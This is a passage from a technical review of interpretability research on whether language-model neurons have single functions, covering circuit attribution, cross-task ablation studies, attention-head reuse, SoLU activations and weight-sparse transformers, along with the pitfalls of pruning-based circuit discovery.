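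Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, so a high attribution and a fitting description did not guarantee that these neurons decided it. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the answer may not depend on it, since the capital of the place containing Dallas would probably still be Austin. Another possibility is that these neurons raise the logits of all five leading answers equally, which would give them a high attribution under this scoring method, but removing them would leave the order of the answers unchanged.

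The 23 neurons were chosen by hand, so they are limited evidence about the rest of the circuit. The other 234, or 91%, may have unclear descriptions, several functions, or roles in steps that nobody has identified. Even if half of the 257 neurons were polysemantic, a researcher could easily find 23 with clear labels. The groups' match with the Claude study is also less surprising than it would be if all 257 neurons fit those groups.

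### One neuron on 50 questions

The clearest result for a single neuron concerns L23/N8079−, which is neuron 8079 in layer 23 when its activation is negative. It had the highest attribution of the "say a capital" neurons. Its automatic description is the word "is" in text about state capitals.

Arora and colleagues tested the neuron on 50 questions of the same form as the Dallas one. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. On most questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas, by scaling this neuron alone.

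This test is more informative than group steering because it changes one neuron, keeps the activation fairly close to its normal range, and covers 50 questions. The result supports the view that the neuron has a single function in this context, moving the answer from the state to its capital. The description of when the neuron is active also fits this effect, since "is" often comes just before the name of a capital.

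However, all 50 questions ask for a state capital, so the results would be the same if the neuron also affected predictions about capital letters or capital gains. The test also covers only the neuron's negative activations.

The website Neuronpedia gives a similar example with learned features. Suppressing the "capital" step for the same Dallas question makes the model answer Texas. Two kinds of unit produce the same change, which supports the proposed sequence of steps.

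### When the description does not match the role

Some of the 23 neurons have descriptions that differ noticeably from their roles in the circuit. One of the "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un". One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, according to its description.

These neurons may still have one function each. The first could promote words with a certain final sound, since "Austin" ends in a sound similar to "un". The second could detect large cities in Texas, with Houston producing the highest activations and Dallas somewhat lower ones. But each neuron could also have two or more functions. The steering tests cannot show which is true, because they changed whole groups of neurons and used only one question.

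Arora and colleagues found many more mismatches when they studied addition. They gave the model all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the sum. For each digit, they calculated the probability that a neuron's attribution was higher on a random sum ending in that digit than on a random one ending in a different digit. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 or 1 means the neuron separates the two groups almost perfectly. For every digit, they found at least one neuron with a value above 0.9.

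One neuron scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. Another scored 0.990 for sums ending in 7, and its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about presidents and history. The description's markings show this neuron active on "201" and "179", just before the final 7, so it could have the same function in both cases, predicting a number that ends in 7. No such explanation is obvious for the neuron that responds to "and".

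The agreement circuit has similar cases. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 had the highest attribution at the subject noun. Its automatic descriptions associate negative activations with references to objects or concepts, and positive ones with the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"). When Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves, they found that the negative activations mostly fell on plural subjects in English. The positive activations fell, less cleanly, on what seemed to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese.

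A careful reader can thus find a grammatical pattern that the automatic description missed. But this neuron may not have a single function in the strict sense. Although both patterns involve plurals, the neuron adds its output vector for one and subtracts it for the other, so its direct effects are opposite. The neuron with the fourth-highest attribution at the same position is even harder to explain. One of its descriptions is about chemical production, and the other lists French words such as "pourrait" ("could") and "va" ("goes").

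Some of these mismatches probably arise because the descriptions cover when a neuron is active, while its role in a circuit depends on its effect. Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the opposites of words in nine languages. One neuron was important when the word was "slow" and the answer was "fast". Its description lists the Spanish and Italian words for "more". In ordinary text, this neuron may be active on "more" because it helps to predict that the idea "faster" comes next. It would then have one function in both cases, but checking this would require measuring its effect on predictions in ordinary text.

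Whether a neuron's description matches its role in a circuit is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence of whether the neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic. Even when the description and the role agree, both can miss another use of the neuron.

### The case for neurons as units

Arora and colleagues make a good case for using neurons to study circuits. Neurons are already part of the model, so researchers do not have to train a separate network or account for its errors in reconstructing activations. They can also study neurons at any point in training. Circuit studies had seldom compared learned features with neurons, so it was unclear how much the features added. On the agreement task, neurons did about as well as learned features.

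Explaining why the model answered "Austin" only requires that neuron 8079 moves the answer from a state to its capital on this kind of question, so the neuron could also have other functions. Arora and colleagues argue that some neurons have large, interpretable effects, and their experiments support this. Their argument does not require those neurons to be monosemantic.

The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better automatic descriptions and better ways of grouping neurons.

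They also suggest that neurons give such small circuits because gated MLPs may have let models represent more features without making their activations less sparse. If so, the same architectural change that helps keep circuits small could also leave more features sharing each layer's neurons.

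## Do neurons keep the same role from one task to another?

The tests of neurons in the agreement and capital-city circuits mostly stayed within one task. To find out whether a neuron has the same role elsewhere, researchers have to compare several tasks in the same model. Two large comparisons from 2026 found that unrelated tasks depend mostly on different neurons, which is good evidence that neurons in ordinary models are specialised to some degree. However, both studies compared sets of neurons, and neither tracked what a single neuron does in each task.

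### Six tasks in five models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani studied five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, working out who receives an object in a sentence, multiple-choice questions about colours mentioned in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard.

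They built each circuit in two steps. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's neurons by attribution and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit then consisted of the neurons that made this cut in at least half of the examples. They repeated the procedure with larger units, namely attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and used three measures to compare the results:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit

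necessity = (accuracy with random units ablated − accuracy with the task's circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits

The random units match the circuit in number and type. For the third measure, suppose a model gets 98% of additions right. Its accuracy falls to 30% without the addition circuit and to an average of 80% without another task's circuit. The specificity gap is the difference between the two drops, 68 − 18 = 50 points.

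Each cell below gives the result with integrated gradients first and the result with RelP second.

| | Neurons | Heads and MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 3.9%, 4.5% | 88.6%, 78.4% |
| Average necessity | 0.49, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.11 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 29.4, 26.8 | 0.7, 5.4 |

Ablating a task's circuit of neurons hurts that task much more than others, but few of the neurons recur from one example to the next. Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur reliably across examples, but ablating one task's circuit hurts the other tasks almost as much as its own.

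### How specific the neurons are

The ablation results are evidence for specialised neurons. If the same neurons were important for most of these tasks, removing one task's neurons would damage performance on the others about as much as on that task. The gaps were slightly larger with mean ablation (36.1 and 30.7 points), so the result does not depend on setting activations to zero.

The circuits also have few neurons in common. Li and Subramani measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It never exceeded 0.19, except for the two sets of science questions, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56.

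But the separation is far from complete. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition, colour and science tasks still lost 26–31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were ablated, compared with 55–100% when their own were. Lost capacity probably explains little of this, since the reported necessity scores imply that ablating a random set of neurons as large as the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by at most about 11%. Some neurons in the other circuits must therefore matter to these tasks too, even if their attribution was too low or too irregular for them to be included in the tasks' own circuits.

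Circuits can also share a fair number of neurons even when their Jaccard index is small. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit found with integrated gradients has about 916 neurons and shares an average of 51 with each of the other five circuits. Random sets of the same sizes would share about nine. Between 6% and 28% of the addition neurons belong to at least one other circuit, depending on how many of the shared neurons are the same from circuit to circuit. With so few tasks, the circuits could be nearly separate even if the average neuron served dozens of tasks, as the earlier calculation of expected overlap showed.

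The choice of tasks also matters, because three of the six are multiple-choice tests and none involves translation, conversation or writing code. A neuron that is specific to addition within this set could have a second function in any of those untested tasks.

### Why so few neurons recur

Median reuse is only about 4% partly because the circuits for single examples are so large. The top 10% comes to between 23,000 and 35,000 neurons, over a hundred times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement. Most of these neurons probably have scores close to zero, so small changes in the input could easily move them above or below the cutoff. Low reuse may therefore be a less serious problem than it sounds for anyone who wants to say what "the addition neurons" do. Circuit size can't be the whole explanation, though, because neurons also recurred much less than heads and MLP blocks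 when the researchers kept only the top 1%.

Another possible reason is that the model uses different neurons for different examples of the same task. Arora and colleagues found neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of a sum. A neuron that matters only when the sum ends in 7 would be important in too few addition problems to reach the 50% threshold, even if it had only one function. Low reuse is therefore not evidence that neurons change roles.

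The specificity results cover only the few neurons that recur in at least half of the examples. In Gemma 2 2B, this left about 170 neurons for the hard science questions and about 6,900 for the colour questions, out of roughly 24,000 in each example's circuit. We learn little about whether the remaining neurons are specific to the task, and they include most of those with high attribution on any particular example.

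A neuron can also recur without contributing to the correct answer. When Li and Subramani ablated the neurons that recurred in the recipient-naming task, the models' accuracy did not change. They then tested units from sparse autoencoders, instead of neurons, in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 units that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top units made the correct name far less probable. They concluded that the recurring units represent the sentence template, while the units that identify the name vary between examples.

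The two attribution methods, integrated gradients and RelP, also selected largely different neurons. For the same task and model, their neuron circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.16, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 28% of their neurons. Addition was the only task where the index exceeded 0.3. Both methods produced circuits that were specific to their tasks, so that general finding seems fairly robust, but whether a particular neuron counts as an addition neuron depends heavily on the method.

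### Forty-six tasks in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the concern about having only six tasks. It compares 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks belong to four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people.

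The 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution for each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Ablating each task's neurons while the model performed each of the other tasks (2,070 combinations) reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5% when they did not.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
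|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The evidence suggests that vocabulary does not fully explain these groups, although tasks about people mention feelings and tasks about the physical world mention objects. Han and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of such words but performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is helpful evidence, though GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many other ways. Direct controls for the similarity of the prompts also supported this conclusion.

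This is the best evidence so far that neurons in ordinary language models are specialised, and it makes it much less likely that the result from six tasks was due to the choice of tasks. But a domain is much broader than a function. A neuron that helped carry digits in arithmetic and close brackets in code would count as specialised for formal reasoning, even though it had two functions.

The 3.0% overlap between domains is also at least 30 times what chance would produce, since two random sets that each contain 0.1% of a model's neurons would share about 0.1% of their members. Some of the shared neurons may have one general function, such as helping to produce an answer in the required format, while others may do different things in different domains. Ablating whole sets cannot distinguish these cases. A few neurons in each set could also be important in other domains even if ablating the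 whole set causes only a small average loss there.

### Attention heads and whole MLP blocks

We can learn very little about neurons from the results for larger units, even though those results seem to show extensive reuse. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit of its top 10% of units has about 24 members, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two circuits made entirely of 24 MLP blocks must share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. Each block contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could depend on all the same blocks without sharing a single neuron.

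Some attention heads shared across tasks seem to have one general role. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 units belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and three of these were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to the words relevant to each task, such as the digits in addition and the names in the recipient task, so the same description fits its role in all six.

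The best-known work on reuse supports a similar reading. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, naming a recipient and naming an object's colour, shared 25 of their 32 most important heads, or 78%. They also tested whether the heads worked in the same way in both tasks.

In the recipient task, inhibition heads signal to later heads which name to ignore. These heads are also active in the colour task, but their signal doesn't help there because it is spread over all the colours mentioned. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the recipient circuit, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the recipient circuit. This is much stronger evidence of a shared function than overlap alone. It also shows that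 a unit can be active in a task and keep its usual function without being useful there, and a circuit search may leave out such a unit.

Other shared heads may not behave this way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) interprets the work of Merullo and colleagues as showing that reuse can occur, which does not establish whether it occurs in another setting. The paper compared two tasks with yes-or-no answers, so the heads shared by both tasks might have been weighing evidence or merely processing the answer. Any comparison between multiple-choice tasks has the same ambiguity.

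Some attention heads clearly have several roles. One head in a four-layer model without MLPs continues repeated sequences in some contexts, attends to the preceding tokens in others, and matches lines of code by indentation in others. Disabling it made predictions worse in all three. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that mostly promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "second" after "first", but also completes acronyms.

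Attention heads may normally have more than one role. In GPT-2 Small, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identified only 14 heads that might have a single role, which suggests that about 90% have at least two. That estimate depends on people judging which learned features are related, but the researchers checked the result for one head without an autoencoder. They wrote test data for two of its apparent tasks, and ablating that head reduced performance on both more than ablating any other head in its layer.

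None of these figures applies to neurons. An attention head can move different information depending on where it attends, so it can vary its role in more ways than a neuron, whose output vector is fixed.

### The same facts with a different question

A unit may behave differently on two tasks because their text differs. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) avoid this problem in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* by keeping the facts fixed and changing only the question.

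Each prompt states whether A connects to B, B connects to C, and A connects directly to C. One question is whether both steps of the path from A through B to C exist, and the other is whether the direct connection exists. If only the two steps exist, the answers are "yes" and "no". The study tested three attention heads and one later point in the residual stream, but no MLP neurons, in each of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

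To measure what a head causes, the researchers shifted its output by two standard deviations in one direction and then in the opposite direction. They recorded how far a later site moved for each unit of the shift:

influence = (later activation after the positive shift − later activation after the negative shift) / 4

These influences changed with the question. In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third rose from 0.011 to 0.024, while its influence on the second went from −0.015 to almost zero.

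The size of the change varied widely between models. We can treat the three influences between heads as a vector and measure the angle between its directions under the two questions, where 0° means the relative pattern is identical. The angle was 31° in Qwen3-14B but only 0.5° in Gemma-2-9B. The change in Gemma was clearer when the measurement included the later point in the residual stream, so its heads may have changed their influence on the rest of the model more than on each other.

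A second experiment examined what the heads respond to. One question asked whether the first fact was present, and the other asked whether the second was. The researchers calculated the average difference in early activations between the two questions, then added it to the model's activations without changing the written question. In Gemma and Qwen, this made the model answer the other question on all 512 prompts where the answers differed. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

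The heads switched as well. We can measure a head's response to a fact by the average squared change in its output when that fact changes from absent to present. For the second of the three heads in Gemma, the response to the first fact fell from 81.6 to 8.4, and the response to the second fact rose from 6.5 to 83.5. The responses of most heads in the later layers of both models changed in the same way.

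This shows that a head's response to the same facts can depend on the task, but it is weaker evidence that the head's function changed, because the head carries whichever fact the question asks about both before and after the switch. So many later heads switched together that it suggests an earlier part of the model selects the fact and the later heads pass it on. The tested heads also individually had little effect on the answer. Restoring either the second or the third head to its original output reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect.

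Mohapatra and Bassett also tested whether the same change in one head has different effects in different contexts. For each prompt, they estimated how the third head responds to changes in the second, once with the early edit and once without it. In Gemma, the estimate from the same condition as the new responses predicted them with 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two estimates. In Qwen, the reduction was only 5.0%.

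In versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on this kind of problem, the same change to the second head affected the third head more when the relevant fact could alter the answer. The average squared response was 40% larger in Gemma and 53% larger in Qwen. In Gemma, however, only one of the two facts tested produced this increase. The other showed a slight effect in the opposite direction after the researchers adjusted for random changes.

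Changing the task therefore changed both what these heads respond to and what they cause, though the change in what they cause was sometimes small. There is good reason to expect something similar for neurons, because later attention patterns and nonlinearities determine how the model uses a neuron's output, and these depend on the rest of the text. One could test this with the same design, by changing the question and measuring both a neuron's activation and the effect of ablating it. Until someone does, the results for heads show only that this kind of change can happen elsewhere in the network.

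### Separating functions that share a neuron

If a neuron does have several functions, it may be possible to separate them by looking at what activates it. This is the purpose of PURE, the method for image models in which Dreyer and colleagues divided a neuron's top images by the contributions of neurons in the layer below:

contribution of lower neuron i = activation of i × change in the upper neuron's activation per unit of i

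Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on both a picture of lipstick and a picture of a boar. If one lower neuron contributes all 6 for the lipstick and another contributes all 6 for the boar, the contributions are (6, 0) and (0, 6), which are easy to tell apart. PURE groups similar contributions, treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron, and assigns any new image to the nearest group.

Dreyer and colleagues compared this method with grouping images by the activations of the neuron's whole layer. Their method produced more coherent groups, as judged by CLIP, a separate model that measures how similar images are. Whole-layer activations reflect everything in the picture, so for a neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, two similar cases could look different because one picture also contained a boat or an aeroplane. Grouping by contributions avoids this problem because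 it leaves out anything that does not affect the neuron.

This method might show whether a neuron in a language model activates for the same reasons in addition and in verb agreement. But the published tests cover only image classifiers, and the method examines the causes of a neuron's activation, not its effects.

Functions may also be separate in the model without each having its own neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, where one task uses a and another uses b. Ablating either neuron damages both tasks. Subtracting their average, a, from both activations instead leaves b and −b, which removes the information used in the first task but keeps the information used in the second.

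Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separations of this kind. They first tried to divide the neurons themselves into two groups, then allowed a rotation of the activations, and finally allowed a more general linear transformation. They tested for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only the first task and removing the other harms only the second. The score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative. If the intended losses are 60 and 50 points and the unintended ones are 10 and 5, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

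This test used small recurrent networks with 256 neurons, trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, the result depended on the activation function. Dividing the neurons into groups gave a score of 0.59 with softplus, a smooth function similar to ReLU, but 0.00 with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. In the tanh networks, a rotation gave 0.37 and the general transformation 0.47, so these networks had separate parts for the two tasks even though no division of their neurons revealed them.

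The evidence from language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues divided the representations of GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models into a part for syntax and a part for meaning, and tested whether each part could be used to find sentences with the same structure or the same meaning. Rotations separated the two much better than dividing up the original coordinates did. But those coordinates come from a layer's representation averaged over all tokens, not from MLP neurons, so there was little reason to expect them to line up with syntax or meaning. The test also measured what information each part contains without ablating either one, so it does not show that the model uses the two parts separately.

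## Does training a model to be sparse give its neurons a single function?

The experiments described so far used models whose developers did not limit how many functions a neuron could have. Researchers have also built models that make it harder for a neuron to have several functions, by limiting either how many neurons can be strongly active at once or how many connections each neuron has. More of the neurons in these models are easy to interpret, and some parts seem to keep one function on all the text the model handles, but nobody has yet shown a language model in which every neuron does.

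### Letting strong activations suppress weak ones

An early attempt changed only the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used a function they call SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives much larger shares to larger numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its share. If four neurons receive (4, 0, 0, 0), the output is almost the same as the input, but if they receive (1, 1, 1, 1), each outputs 1/4. A feature that lines up with one neuron therefore keeps nearly all of its size, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it.

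To test whether this helped, three of the researchers judged neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two looking at about 20 texts that strongly activated it, and called the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons passed with SoLU and 35% without. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%. They judged only 60 neurons from each model, so the difference in the largest model could easily be chance.

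SoLU by itself made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding a normalisation step after SoLU that rescales each vector to a standard size, but this step also undoes some of SoLU's suppression. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector to a quarter of its size, normalisation scales it back up. Features spread over many neurons can therefore still be passed on when no feature that lines up with a neuron is present.

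The judges looked at activations before the normalisation, but the neurons in the sense used here are the values after it, which the down-projection reads. One researcher sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among its weaker activations, unrelated text was much more common after the normalisation than before. This check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that part of the improvement came from measuring at a point where the other features were too small to notice.

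Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. The measure covers only strong activations, and an architecture designed to make those look clean may leave the weak ones as mixed as before. SoLU still made some neurons much easier to find, such as one each for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues limited the number of nonzero weights instead. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, spreading one concept over many coordinates uses up scarce connections. Training therefore favors keeping each concept in few places. This makes single-function neurons more likely but doesn't guarantee them, since a neuron with just two incoming connections can be active for two unrelated reasons, one for each connection.

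The sparse models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started by allowing every weight to be nonzero, then gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. They still computed gradients for the zeroed weights, so a lost connection could return later.

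They then wrote 20 tasks in Python, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. In a third, it has to write one closing bracket or two, depending on whether a list is inside another list.

The circuit for each task was the smallest found with a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. The sixteenfold reduction in circuit size compared with dense models is measured in connections and averaged over these tasks. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so its units were necessary as well as sufficient.

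### The string-closing circuit

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. It has 12 units and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two values at the opening quotation mark. A "quote detector", number 985, is positive for both kinds of mark. A "quote type classifier", number 460, is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
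2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark, and copies the classifier's value to the position where the string should end. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark and a negative one with a single mark.

The classifier has opposite activations for the two kinds of mark, but one description, "the type of quotation mark", covers both activations and their opposite effects. Gao and colleagues refer to units 985 and 460 as neurons in their text, but as coordinates of the residual stream in the caption to their diagram. The difference matters because these models use GELU, an activation function whose output never falls below about −0.17, so a large negative value would have to belong to the coordinate that the MLP writes to, not to a neuron.

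Gao and colleagues also checked whether the units in this circuit have the same meaning in all of the training text, and found that some did and others did not. The successful example they published is a coordinate of an attention block's output that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. They say they picked it because it was unusually clean. It is good evidence that sparse training can produce a unit with one function across contexts, but because they don't report how many units passed, it doesn't show how often sparse training produces such a neuron.

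Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a less clear-cut case in a published weight-sparse model. One MLP neuron has its highest activations on the Python keyword "for" and its most negative ones on the function "sorted". The two often occur together, as in a loop over a sorted list, but detecting words used in loops would not explain why the activations have opposite signs. Lin and colleagues caution that they have not fully validated the tools used here. If the activations were measured after GELU, the negative activations must also be small.

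### The other 32 connections

The string-closing circuit relies mostly on two MLP units and two attention channels. Together these have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues consider the small total encouraging, because someone could examine all 41 connections without starting from a particular task. In a dense model of the same width, a single neuron has 4,096 connections.

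The remaining 32 connections show how much a study of one task can leave out. Some may pass the same information to other parts of the model, since whether a string is open affects many predictions besides its closing mark. Others may activate the same units for unrelated reasons. Only the first kind is compatible with a single function, so we cannot infer the number of functions from the number of unused connections.

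Other circuits are harder to examine this way. The main parts of the circuit for tracking a variable's type have 100 connections. In the circuit for nested lists, the six main channels have 283 connections, and another 59 units that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add 1,217. Gao and colleagues expect that either circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

They also say that not all units in their circuits are monosemantic, especially in more complex tasks. Concepts are often "smeared across a number of nodes which also perform other tasks", although much less than in dense models. They suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition within small groups of units may be more efficient than none, or the models may be too narrow, with thousands of units where sparse autoencoders often have millions. If narrowness is the cause, wider models should have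 fewer shared units, whereas if some superposition is more efficient, some sharing would remain at any width.

### When pruning changes what a unit does

The clean labels in these circuits also depend on the pruning method, which finds a circuit by switching off the rest of the model. A 2026 replication using small models trained on simple stories confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones, but it also found that a pruned circuit can work differently from the model it came from.

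The replication's clearest test used a nonsense task. In the original task, the model has to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match the name in it. In the altered version, the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule that a model would have no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that chose the correct word more than 95% of the time. That is larger than the circuit for the original task, which needed about ten units, but still small enough to be mistaken for a real discovery.

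Pruning can also change what a unit responds to. In one pruned circuit, a unit was negative on female names and near zero on male ones. In the full model, the same unit was positive on male names and near zero on female ones. To see how this could happen, suppose a unit adds 2 for any name and subtracts 2 for a female name. Its activation is then 2 for male names and 0 for female ones. If pruning removes the input that detects names in general, the activations become 0 and −2. The unit still distinguishes the two groups, but the label "female names" would be wrong for the full model.

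One unit identified questions in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. The unit was a coordinate of an MLP's output, not a neuron, but pruning also changes the inputs of neurons, so the same could happen to them. A label taken from a pruned circuit can therefore be wrong about the full model, even on the task for which researchers found the circuit.

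The replication also compared how circuits and models generalise. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by choosing the pronoun that fits the first name or by avoiding the one that fits the second. The full model was right 89% of the time on such sentences and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must do more than avoid the second name's pronoun. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender.

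Normalisation explains part of the problem. The last normalisation step divides the residual stream by its overall size. Switching off most units reduces that size, so the step magnifies the remaining units' contributions. A few units with a weak effect in the full model can then seem sufficient. In the replication, the circuits became much larger when the divisor was fixed at its value in the full model.

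These results show a fault in the pruning method, but they provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself produces better neurons, a limitation acknowledged in the replication. Most of the replication's tests used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Mean ablation may give more faithful circuits, though in the replication those circuits needed about 100 units to match a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with ones from other inputs.

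At least one of the original circuits did predict how the unpruned model would behave. The circuit for nested lists implies that the model detects nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

### One weight at a time

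Studying single weights on general text avoids both pruning and choosing a task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests whether one short description can predict when a given weight matters. The researchers set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. They show these tokens to a language model, which writes a small Python function meant to return "true" wherever the weight matters. They then test the function by removing the weight everywhere and restoring it at selected tokens.

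Write L₀ for the intact model's loss and L₋ for the loss with the weight removed. Let L_f be the loss when the weight is present only where the function returns "true", and L_¬f the loss when it is present only everywhere else. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_¬f − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. Restoring it only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss to 2.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the function is true on no more than half of all tokens.

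The second condition rules out functions that score well only because they are true on almost every token. A function that is true on a random 40% of tokens should recover about 40% of the effect, and the other 60% of tokens should recover the rest, for a score of about 0.4. If functions can be true on at most half of the tokens, random ones should score no more than about 0.5.

Checking whether the token is "import" or "from" almost perfectly explains when one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model matters. Restoring the weight on only those tokens recovered its whole effect, while restoring it on only the other tokens recovered none.

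The language model wrote 100 candidate functions for each weight, and the researchers tested the best on held-out text. They also repeated the scoring on ten separate samples of text. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its score is above the threshold and reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Training text | Weights | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
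| From Gao and colleagues | Python code | Sparse | 15% |
| From the replication | Simple stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| From the replication | Simple stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | General text | Dense | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate is more than six times the dense model's. Pythia's training text was much more varied, which may make its weights harder to describe for reasons unrelated to sparsity.

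The abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives higher figures, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the share of weights that passed on a single sample of new text. A later version of the abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, also above the robust rates. Repeated samples matter most for dense models, where many weights that passed once probably did so by chance. In Pythia, only 47% of the variation between weights' scores remained after the researchers allowed for differences between samples, compared with 85–90% in the sparse models.

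The percentages also depend on which language model writes the functions. Switching among four writing models changed the basic pass rate by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the sparse and dense models stayed the same. The comparison between sparse and dense models is therefore much more reliable than the exact figure of 15%.

### From weights to neurons

A neuron can have several functions even if each of its weights has a single description. For example, a neuron could have nine incoming weights, each with a clear role, and be active for nine unrelated reasons. Conversely, several weights that look obscure on their own could combine to detect one simple thing.

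One neuron in the Python model is active mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. The pipeline found a separate description for each weight, some of them specific to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. "Detects numbers" covers most of these descriptions, so this looks like one function with several parts. The neuron also adds the same output vector for every number, scaled by its activation, so later layers can distinguish the kinds of number in its output only by strength.

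A neuron in the sparse model trained on stories is more complicated. Its highest values are on verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects, which they sorted into five roles:

- Six weights activate the neuron on verbs of speech.
- Three suppress it on verbs of thought, such as "believed".
- One suppresses it on "would" and "could".
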